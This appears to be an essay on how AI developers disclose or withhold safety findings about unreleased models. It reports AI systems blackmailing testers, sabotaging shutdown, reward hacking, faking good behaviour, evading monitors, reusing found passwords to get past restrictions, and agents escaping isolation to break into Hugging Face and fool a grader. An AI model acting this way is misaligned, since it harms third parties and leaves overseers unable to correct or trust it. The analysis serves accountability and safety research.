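Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse, like a flaw in locks, was often harder to fix than a software flaw. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can change people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They deliberately left out other benefits of openness, such as letting outsiders hold laboratories to account.

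Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion doesn't fully apply to safety findings. They were mainly considering the misuse of tools that work as intended, whereas a safety finding often describes a fault in the model, which the developer may be able to repair. For accidental harms, they expected that fixing the technology would be a key solution. Attackers also have difficulty exploiting a weakness in a model they can't access. The risk is greater if the company has trained its public models in a similar way, because the same attack may work on them.

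Scientists in other fields have often published the existence of a danger but withheld the details needed to reproduce it. Wasil and colleagues give an example from 2012, when researchers discovered a new form of a highly lethal nerve toxin. The researchers left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but shared it with colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. In computer security, people who find a flaw usually report it to those who can fix it, then tell the public after it is fixed.

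A delay can also give officials time to make rules. In 2011 an American advisory board reviewed research on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals, and recommended removing crucial details of the method. Leading researchers then paused such work for about a year while officials developed new safety standards. *Science* eventually published the research. The board's advice was not binding, and some scientists have said they would have published against such advice.

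These compromises work because a biologist can announce a toxin without providing the means to make it. An AI developer can do the same with a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. But if a warning describes an ability that the developer wants to hide, giving the warning reveals the ability.

Attackers may also want to steal the model itself. METR, which favors more openness, accepts that hiding a model's existence or capabilities provides some security, because potential thieves don't know what there is to steal. METR gives no example of an announcement that led to a theft. Bostrom points out that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden thing is valuable. For example, *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

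### Losing money

The commercial harm is the easiest of these to believe. Companies make money partly by knowing things their competitors don't, and Bostrom treats the loss of intellectual property as a separate hazard, but he defines it as a harm to the company. It is not obvious why the public should accept a worse understanding of a dangerous model to protect the developer's profits.

Wasil and colleagues offer a possible reason for a company to withhold information. If powerful AI is likely to be dangerous, it may matter a great deal that a careful company builds it first, and a careful company that gives away its lead could make everyone less safe. But nearly any developer can claim to be the careful one. To assess that claim, outsiders would need to know how the developer handles safety, which is the sort of information the company proposes to withhold.

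Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that publishing can also be profitable, because it attracts investors and talented researchers. The commercial argument for secrecy is therefore much stronger for training methods than for safety findings in general. It is perhaps strongest of all for embarrassing findings, but Conjecture states that its policy, which covers information that could advance AI capabilities, does not apply to "PR hazards" or "reputational hazards".

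### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption to the arguments so far, which treat silence as the safe choice and disclosure as the one that needs defending. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, was responding to proposals that outside evaluators should verify AI companies' safety claims. She thinks this is premature because most of the claims are too vague to verify or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a test of good behavior because it learned in training to game such tests.

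Cotra argues that the field first needs far more concrete evidence about the risk and about what companies do to manage it. She says companies should produce much of this evidence themselves, and outside investigators can help. She asks the investigators to aim for "evidence transparency" by publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would then not have to trust the investigators' judgment on difficult scientific questions, though they would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying.

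One of the three benefits Cotra expects is common knowledge between companies. To agree on safety standards, developers need to know each other's practices in enough detail to try them on their own systems. Exchanging these details privately is hard for social and legal reasons, so developers learn mainly from what their competitors publish. Cotra often talks to company researchers who read rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical help with training and monitoring, but these documents are rarely detailed enough to be as useful as they could be.

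This benefit is hard to separate from the harm to the company, because the reader who learns how to monitor a model properly is a competitor. Details of monitoring could also help somebody evade it. Still, a description of a monitoring system is much less useful for building a more powerful model than a description of training methods, so developers could publish a good deal more about monitoring without revealing how they train their models.

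A second benefit is that outsiders can participate. Scientists who don't work for AI companies know too little about what happens inside them to contribute much to discussions of standards. A catastrophe would harm these scientists as much as it would harm company staff, but they have less to gain from rapid progress. Cotra thinks standards would strike a different balance between safety and speed if outsiders helped write them.

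There is some direct evidence that outsiders notice things that insiders miss. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, another of her posts from 2026, Cotra describes the work on METR's report about AI agents inside four companies. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the information behind the report. One employee spent three weeks hiding his impressions from his own manager during their regular meetings. When the companies had finished their redactions and METR could consult more people, those people raised "a whole host of new considerations and framings". This is one case, told by somebody with a stake in it, but it shows how secrecy can weaken an investigation even when the investigators have access to confidential material.

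The restrictions had also limited what METR could ask. It had to show in advance that each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of the training process, which might have revealed a problem METR had not thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

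Finally, evidence transparency lets readers judge an evaluator's work. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it did excellent work or is just friendly with the company it evaluated. If it has to publish its evidence and methods, other scientists can find any mistakes. This is the strongest of the three benefits because it relies on the way readers check any scientific work, not on a forecast of how companies will respond.

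Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and have to allow redactions of intellectual property. When METR investigated how OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic were in a much worse position because most of the best evidence was missing.

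In her post on total research transparency, she also discusses a proposal to let any AI researcher see nearly everything that any other could see, including training code. She thinks this would make AI much easier to govern, but would eliminate nearly all of the companies' intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China.

### A right to know

Cotra's reasons are about getting better answers, but METR had earlier argued that the public was entitled to some answers in any case. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) criticizes safety policies that concentrate on testing a model before its release. Unlike a car or a toy, a powerful model can do harm before it is on sale. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it might pursue goals of its own, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. The company would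 impose such risks on people without their knowledge or consent. METR concluded that the public deserves to know what the company is doing about these risks, and that independent experts should scrutinize its measures.

Knowing about a capability can also protect people. METR's example is an image generator that can produce extremely realistic pictures of anything. People who know it exists can be suspicious of a shocking photograph that others may believe.

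The claim of a right is a moral one, so evidence can't settle it, but its factual premise looks better supported than it did when METR wrote. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. Internal models may also be less protected than public ones. In October 2026 the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed", according to *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026).

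METR asked companies for less than full disclosure. It compared responsible disclosure of AI capabilities to the handling of software flaws, which researchers don't announce the moment they find them. It mainly asked for policies that explain how a company will decide whether to build a more powerful model, how it will disclose dangerous capabilities and how it will limit the risks. A company can publish such a policy without revealing much about any particular model, but the public therefore can't learn from it what has gone wrong with one.

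### Solving the same problem twice

A less dramatic harm of silence is wasted work. If one company discovers how to stop its models from deceiving their monitors and keeps the method to itself, every other company has to find its own or do without. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished. Much of it may be unpublished only because writing a paper takes time and many results are minor.

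But safety can also be a selling point. Self-driving-car companies have been reluctant to share crash data, partly because they consider knowledge about safety a competitive advantage. Nobody has measured how much safety research AI companies duplicate, or how much faster that research would go if they published more. Some duplication is useful, because a result is more reliable when a second team has found it independently. But the teams have to compare their results to get this benefit, and they can't if both keep them secret.

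### The gap between internal and public models

Another argument against silence is that well-meaning attempts to keep risky models from the public may make an AI takeover more likely, as the AI Futures Project warns in *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026). If a company uses a model internally to build its successor, and the first model has bad goals, it may pass them on. By the time anyone outside the company sees the successor, it may be capable enough to conceal the problem or resist attempts to fix it, so testing a model just before its release comes too late. A long delay also gives society less time to understand what AI can do and leaves a small group with sole access to the best systems.

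The post recommends not delaying a model's release unless the company also slows its development and internal use, though a delay probably reduces the near-term risk that people will use the model to make weapons or attack computers. Public access also helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or train cheaper models on its output. The author considered this plausibly the biggest drawback of release. He tentatively concluded that the benefits still outweigh the drawbacks, but wrote that he could easily change his mind.

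In December, Patel (2026) went further in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. He proposed that no company should be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. He argued that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to sell a model, it shouldn't let that model develop the next one.

Patel thinks a company must solve all the problems of public release before it can safely let a model build another. That isn't obviously right, because a public model has to withstand strangers who deliberately try to misuse it, for example to make a bioweapon, and most of a company's engineers don't want to do that. His point about monitoring is stronger, since monitors that can't detect a model helping someone make a weapon are unlikely to detect it tampering with its successor's training data.

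Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart from METR's assessment of Anthropic to compare the best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about five points on Anthropic's capability index. For Model 2, Mowshowitz treated 1.5 points as roughly a month of progress. At that rate, the average gap was a little over three months. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it.

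Patel expects the gap to grow, because preparing a model for customers takes work that a company could put into building the next one, and because the same number of months will bring more progress as research speeds up.

Safety warnings may contribute to the gap, because a company that announces its model is dangerous will find it harder to release it soon afterwards. Kokotajlo's proposal would keep the models themselves away from terrorists while telling the public what they can do. He suggested that companies publish the test scores of their best internal systems once they reach a certain level, let at least ten thousand outside researchers use the models under heavy monitoring, and explain publicly why they believe the systems are safe. He estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety arguments, though he gave no calculation.

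Kokotajlo's disagreement with Conjecture goes much deeper than how many details to publish. Conjecture treats news about capabilities as a harm that a developer should avoid. Kokotajlo sees public knowledge of what the most powerful systems can do as one of the main benefits of disclosure, and he is willing to let some bad actors find out sooner to get it.

### Would a duty to disclose backfire?

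If companies had to publish every safety problem they found, they might look for fewer of them. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which Claude tried to blackmail people, and much of the press coverage treated this as a fault specific to Claude. Companies that never ran such experiments received no bad headlines, so an executive could conclude that avoiding them protects a company's reputation.

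Bostrom cites a study that found a related effect at the US Federal Reserve. After the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings, members voiced fewer dissenting opinions and the quality of debate seemed to fall, even though the transcripts come out only after about five years. Safety researchers who expect outsiders to read their internal messages might likewise become less frank about a model that worries them. But the study covered what people said in meetings, so it isn't evidence about whether companies would stop running tests.

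A government could respond by requiring companies to run the tests as well as report the results, so that they couldn't avoid bad results by not testing. It could also make disclosure less risky. In 2015 Congress gave American companies legal protection when they shared information about cyber threats. Wasil and colleagues report that this did not completely remove companies' worries about liability, and that it did little to increase trust in the arrangement among organizations outside the private sector. Legal protection also wouldn't prevent bad publicity.

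### Telling the motives apart

A developer often has both safety and commercial reasons to keep the same information secret. When Anthropic redacts information that could accelerate other developers, outsiders can't tell whether it is trying to slow a dangerous race, protect its lead, or both. OpenAI gave both kinds of reasons for what it left out of its GPT-4 report. In 2025, former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

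The people who decide may not be able to separate the motives either. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets gain status and power from it, so it is no surprise that they consider publication dangerous. Bostrom adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests. That is a reason to be skeptical of secrecy in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular secret is justified.

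Conjecture tried to deal with this by limiting its policy to one kind of harm and by asking staff to practice "meta-honesty". Staff who are asked directly should admit that they are following a policy that hides things, and explain why. Outsiders can then argue with the reason, but they can't check whether the hidden material fits it, because the company's own chief executive oversees all the secrets.

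Wasil and colleagues suggest that each company set up a review board of staff from its safety, governance and security teams to advise on what to publish. They concede that board members might fear retaliation if they opposed a publication the leadership wanted. Members could also fear retaliation if they wanted to publish something the leadership would rather hide.

Wasil and colleagues also propose a "responsive release" system, in which researchers write up a sensitive finding, store it privately with a timestamp and attach a statement of why they are withholding it. They publish the write-up and the statement when another team announces a similar result, or may do so after a set period. Robert Hooke used a similar method in the 17th century, publishing his law of springs as an anagram so that he could later prove he had found it first. The system would protect the researchers' credit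 and keep a record of why they withheld the finding. It works poorly for safety warnings, since the finding might come out only after somebody else had run into the same problem. Wasil and colleagues would allow exceptions for research whose safety benefits outweigh the downsides, and most warnings would need one.

Outsiders can at least check whether a company is consistent. A company worried about revealing what its internal model can do should be as quiet about the model's successes as about its failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicized mathematical proofs by their unreleased models, so neither can easily argue that the existence of a very capable internal model is too sensitive to mention. They may still have good reasons to withhold a training method or a way around a safeguard. But fear of helping rivals does not convincingly explain why a company would publish a model's proofs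 and withhold the fact that the same model deceived its monitors.

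## What can a developer publish about a system it has not released?

A developer with a good reason to protect a training method or a way around a safeguard can publish a warning that omits those details or makes them less specific. It can round a result, describe what a model did without describing the task, edit a transcript, wait until the model is no longer new, or recreate the problem in a different model. Any of these can mislead readers, even if everything the developer publishes is true.

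### Rounding off a result

Coarsening means replacing an exact result with a range, a category or a statement about a threshold. Suppose an internal model breaks out of its test environment in 37 of 1,000 attempts. The developer could publish "between 1% and 10%", from which readers can see that the escape was more than a one-off, but rivals learn little they can compare their own models against. "Rarely" would reveal less about the figure, but readers will interpret it as anything from one time in twenty to one in a million.

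A range works best if people would respond in the same way to every value inside it. If the developer has promised to stop using any model that escapes more than 5% of the time, readers can't tell from "between 1% and 10%" whether the model is within the limit, which is what they need to know. "Between 1% and 5%" would show that it is, and would protect the exact figure almost as well.

Developers often coarsen their findings into risk ratings. In August 2026, as Axios reported, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's formal argument still supported "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Readers could not have told from the rating alone whether Anthropic had found its models more dangerous or had lost some confidence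 in its own tests, but the company also published its reasoning.

A developer reveals the least by saying only whether it has crossed a threshold. Readers then depend on the threshold's definition, which the developer usually writes and can change. In its August report, Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research and said it had not crossed it. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He also expects that Anthropic would change a threshold, or find another way to ignore the crossing, if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

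### Leaving out the task

The task a model was doing often reveals more about its capabilities than its misbehavior does. Suppose that during a week-long chip design project, an internal model uses a password it was told not to touch. The safety finding is that it used the password, but rivals would be more interested in its ability to work on chip design for a week. The developer can leave out the project and still report that the model found the password and used it despite being told not to.

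Readers also need to know what pressure the model was under, which a developer can easily leave out when it omits the task. To judge the behavior, they need to know what the model's instructions were, whether the situation was real, and whether testers had set it up to provoke a bad choice. The developer can explain all of this without describing a difficult task.

A well-known test of Claude Opus 4 shows what happens when this context is left out. Anthropic published the test in May 2025, in the 120-page system card it released with the model. As Goldman (2025) describes in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails showing that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. When the testers prompted the model to consider the long-term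 consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair. They had designed the scenario so that the model had to either accept being shut down or resort to manipulation.

Many headlines reported that the model "will scheme" or had "resorted to blackmail" but left out the scenario. Anyone who doubted them could look up the setup in the system card. If Anthropic had published only the behavior, as a developer might for an internal model, nobody could have corrected the impression the headlines gave. Leaving out the task can also make an event sound milder than it was, since "the model took an action its testers had not authorized" could describe something trivial.

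### What candor cost Anthropic

Anthropic received a lot of abuse on social media for what it published about Opus 4, including a test in which the model reported apparent wrongdoing to the authorities. Some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Anthropic had launched Opus 4 with stricter safety measures than any of its earlier models, but some critics did not find this reassuring enough.

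Goldman thought that other companies would probably disclose less to avoid a backlash like the one over Opus 4. She pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model, and that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Both happened before that backlash, so they show only that companies were already reluctant to disclose.

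Staying quiet did not fully protect OpenAI either. Within days, Palisade Research, an outside group that studies dangerous capabilities, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Palisade could test o3 because it was available to the public. A company that keeps quiet about an internal model runs much less risk of this kind of embarrassment, because outsiders cannot test the model.

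There is no sign that the Opus 4 episode did Anthropic lasting commercial harm. Lü reports market estimates that put its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 above $11.5 billion, compared with $787 million a year earlier. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the bad headlines, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers. Openness seems to have helped Anthropic among specialists. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of the company's risk reports, called the August 2026 one a "moderately positive update" although it disclosed many mistakes. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but hadn't expected Anthropic to admit to all of them. His praise depends on the assumption that the company did not silently leave out the worst ones.

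### Edited transcripts

A transcript records what a model was told, what it wrote while reasoning, which commands it ran and what they returned. A developer can publish one with code, file names and working attack commands replaced by neutral descriptions, keeping the order of events intact. In an invented example, an agent gets a permission error, writes that the restriction is probably a mistake, finds an administrator's password in a log and uses it. The developer can remove the password's location and the code the agent was working on. Readers will still see that the agent noticed the restriction and chose to get around it, and they will find the transcript more convincing than a summary.

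Readers will also trust the transcript more than a summary, so bad editing will mislead them more. Suppose a user told the agent, 300 steps before the error, to finish the job by any means necessary. A developer might cut those steps because they show how long the agent can work unaided. But the cut would also remove the instruction, and readers would blame the model for something the user had encouraged.

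Even a well-edited transcript shows only one run, which the developer may have picked as the most alarming of ten thousand or the mildest of twelve. The developer can address this by stating how many runs it examined and how it chose the one it published. The count reveals fairly little about the model's abilities, unless the misbehavior takes skill.

### Waiting

A developer can also wait to publish everything until the model goes on sale or a better one exists, when the details are less useful to rivals. Anthropic's testers found the blackmail before Opus 4 was released, and the company reported it at launch.

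If a company never intends to release a model, it can't time its publications to a launch. Publishing on a fixed schedule solves part of this problem, and it is how the public heard about Model 2. The August Risk Report came out 30 days after the date it described. Mowshowitz said that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. If research is moving twice as fast as before, a 30-day delay covers what used to be two months of progress.

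Delay can also give outsiders a false picture of the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's November findings, discusses how Anthropic's models improved over time. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) From the public models alone, a reader could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz writes that this argument fails once the internal models are included. People who relied on released models were therefore a few months behind and also had reason to believe something different about where the company was heading.

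### Recreating the problem in another model

A developer can sometimes avoid describing its internal model by reproducing the problem in a model built for the purpose. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, does something close to this. It studies reward hacking, in which a model cheats the program that grades its work, for example by ending a coding test early with a signal that the grader wrongly records as a pass. Developers had seen this kind of cheating in real training, and the researchers wanted to know what else a model might learn from it.

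The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text. They taught it about ways to cheat, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by mentioning them in its instructions. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training runs, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on.

The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to seem well-behaved while hiding other aims. The researchers found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, even though the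 model continued to cheat.

Other developers could use both the warning and the remedy without learning anything about Anthropic's latest model. But the researchers had told the model how to cheat and selected the tasks, so the experiment could not show how often ordinary training produces the same result. It also could not show whether any model Anthropic was using internally at the time had the problem. Outsiders would have needed Anthropic's training tasks to repeat the experiment exactly.

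Recreating a behavior in a weaker model is least useful for the most worrying findings. If only the newest model is skilled enough to hide its plans from a monitor, the developer can't recreate that behavior in a weaker one. Readers would learn nothing about the danger from a failed attempt.

### How a risk report is built

A risk report combines several of these techniques in a long argument about how much danger a company's models pose as of a certain date, whereas a system card describes a particular model. Anthropic's August report assesses the risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings, from automated research, and from biological and chemical weapons. For these it considers both the total risk and how much Anthropic adds to it, given that other developers exist.

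The section on misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model might do catastrophic harm, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and defends eight main claims. It divides the misalignment that might lead to such harm into three kinds: misalignment the company already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The risk from each is a product:

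risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts the formula but calls it an accounting identity, which is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure its terms. Anthropic mostly rates the terms in words, such as "low" or "very unlikely".

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to work against the company's oversight without leaving signs. Anthropic concedes that if this claim is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. As evidence for the claim, it reports that the models are bad at complicated reasoning that they don't write down, and at disguising what they do.

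Arguing that a model is safe because it can't do something necessarily tells rivals about the limits of its abilities. This argument also stops working as models improve. A developer would then have to argue that its safeguards could contain a model that has covert capabilities, and publishing the details of those safeguards would give such a model what it needs to evade them.

Mowshowitz, as an outsider, found the claims about training especially hard to judge. One is that Anthropic's training methods were somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment throughout its models. Readers can't assess this without knowing the methods, which are among the things a developer has the most reason to keep secret.

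The report also includes a list of its limitations, an account of past mistakes and Claude's review of the misalignment section. Claude raised a concern, which Mowshowitz shares, that the company's training may have taught its models to do well on the tests it uses to check them. Publishing the criticism was sensible, but a review by one of the company's own models can't replace an independent one.

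### What the private version adds

Anthropic writes a fuller text and removes some of it for the public. It made the passages removed from its 2025 pilot report available to METR, to an internal group called the Stress-Testing Team, and to its technical employees more broadly. Letting so many employees read the full text is a useful safeguard because many of them could notice if the public version were badly misleading.

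The cuts vary in size. In the table of contents of its February 2026 report, Anthropic replaced the title of an entire appendix with "Appendix redacted". Other cuts may remove only a number or a phrase expressing doubt, but a small cut like this can change the meaning more than a large one.

An argument that looks weak in public can still be weak when read with the redacted material. METR (2026) found this when it reviewed the section on automated research in the February report. Even after seeing non-public material, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because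 other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that a company may find it easier to let others discuss whether its models are dangerous than how fast they are improving. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the internal version of the August text for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research was published two weeks later without most of its best evidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because the misalignment review was fairly light, was based only on the report, and contained less to remove.

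### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI R&D had sped up considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, so the statement was true but could give readers the wrong idea.

The policy behind the statement measures how quickly models improve, which is different from how productive researchers are. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a doubling means making two years' worth of progress in one year, compared with a baseline without significant help from AI. The public wording therefore covered a wide range of situations:

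| Acceleration | Progress in one year, at the baseline pace | Fits "not yet by a factor of 2"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 14.4 months | Yes |
| 1.5 | 18 months | Yes |
| 1.97 | 23.6 months | Yes |
| 2 | 24 months | No |

METR's figure of 1.97 falls short of a full doubling by about 11 days of baseline progress a year. A reader who knew only the public wording, and considered every value between 1 and 2 equally likely, would have guessed 1.5, which is too low by more than five months of baseline progress a year.

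Well-informed people had expected much less than a doubling. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Being told "not yet by a factor of 2" would have given neither of them a reason to change their minds.

METR's suggested wording, "roughly two", would have solved most of the problem. A fuller version could have included the private report's central estimate and its doubts in both directions without mentioning a training method, a test or a model. Rivals would have learned that Anthropic was moving quickly, but not how. The figure can't have been very sensitive, because Anthropic soon published similar ones. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's findings, gave an estimate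 of at least 1.5, and that the card for a Haiku model gave one of about 1.7.

Anthropic's wording was still a defensible best guess. The 1.97 comes from a single indicator, and a factor of two would not have crossed the threshold by itself. The policy also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that a continuing trend would likely bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had other causes, though it considered AI a key factor in sustaining the faster pace since then.

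METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) criticized the public version for understating the acceleration, but did not say that Anthropic had reached the wrong answer. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July, though according to Zinner, most of the researchers concerned, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not. Readers of the public version could not have known that the question was so close.

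This mattered because an early-warning threshold is meant to give people time to prepare. Anthropic's plans for that stage include recording all critical AI development work inside the company and using AI to watch for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems. A reader who believed the factor was 1.3 would not think it urgent to ask whether those measures were ready. METR's correction came 83 days after the report. At nearly double speed, that is enough time for more than five months of progress at the old pace.

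Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly on the choice of words. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the policy, responded to METR's wider assessment, published on the same day. Brinsa quotes him as writing that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a reasonable defense of withholding training data or internal forecasts, but a poor one for choosing "not yet by a factor of 2" over "roughly two", which contains no more detail.

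In filings for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors on October 26 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. On November 9, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

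Anthropic had told investors far more than the August wording told the public, but it gave no measurements. It also did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A threshold that a company can meet by expecting something is useful as an early warning, but outsiders can't check whether the company has met it unless they see the forecast.

### Choosing what to count

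A developer can also publish figures on how its own staff use AI, but these are a poor measure of how quickly its models are improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Brinsa reports that in informal polls METR saw, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated the improvement of the models themselves at a factor of about two. Researchers who set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a long training run, and the experiment may produce nothing useful.

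A developer can make its internal progress look dramatic or modest by choosing what to count, without publishing a false number. If two companies published the same measure, the public could see which was speeding up faster, but the companies would also learn this about each other.

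## What is disclosed when an unreleased system causes an incident?

A developer can choose when to publish a risk report and spend weeks on the wording, but it has much less control over what is disclosed after an incident. If an internal model damages somebody else's systems, the victim has its own records and may speak first, and the developer has to explain what happened before it fully knows. The developer's account, like any safety finding, also shows what the model was able to do.

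The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many of them found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face's systems. Most were copies of an internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

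The public learned about this in stages:

- July 16: Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in, without knowing whose it was.
- July 21: OpenAI said its models were responsible.
- July 28–29: OpenAI added details about the internal model, and Hugging Face published a post-mortem.
- August 5: OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that agents had been leaving each other messages since May.
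- August 26: OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published the results of an outside investigation.
- September 30: METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate.

### The first accounts

Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting", as KQED reported. Readers learned that some AI system could carry out a break-in involving more than 17,000 automated actions, but not who had built the system. OpenAI didn't know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. It didn't find evidence that its agents were involved until July 20, while investigating an alert about its own network. By then the break-in was public and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, so OpenAI could no longer keep the incident secret.

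In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) openly described what the models could do. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" had found and combined previously unknown flaws in real systems without access to the source code. It published these preliminary findings partly so that defenders would know what models could now do.

Parts of this first account were misleading. "Pre-release" suggested that the more capable model was a coming product. A week later OpenAI explained that it was a research prototype never intended for the public, and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to break into Hugging Face. Customers and rivals could then stop treating the attack as a sign of what OpenAI's next product could do. In August, however, OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that a different internal model had regained administrator access to one of the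 company's own systems on July 19. That model belonged to the same family as the forthcoming Astra, though its later training was different. This disclosure made the July statement less reassuring, though the statement was still true.

OpenAI had also said that the models were after the solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to fool. This correction matters for preventing a repeat, because guarding the answers more closely would not have stopped agents that could already produce them.

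OpenAI was still investigating in July, which was a reasonable excuse for saying little, but Hugging Face, the victim, said much more. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points OpenAI published alongside it.

### What the August reports revealed

OpenAI's technical report describes the main internal model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other abilities. Rivals learned from this which qualities OpenAI had been trying to improve, and that a model didn't need to be much larger than a public one to do what this one did. OpenAI could hardly have left out the training, because it blamed the incident partly on agents that would not give up and took on each other's goals.

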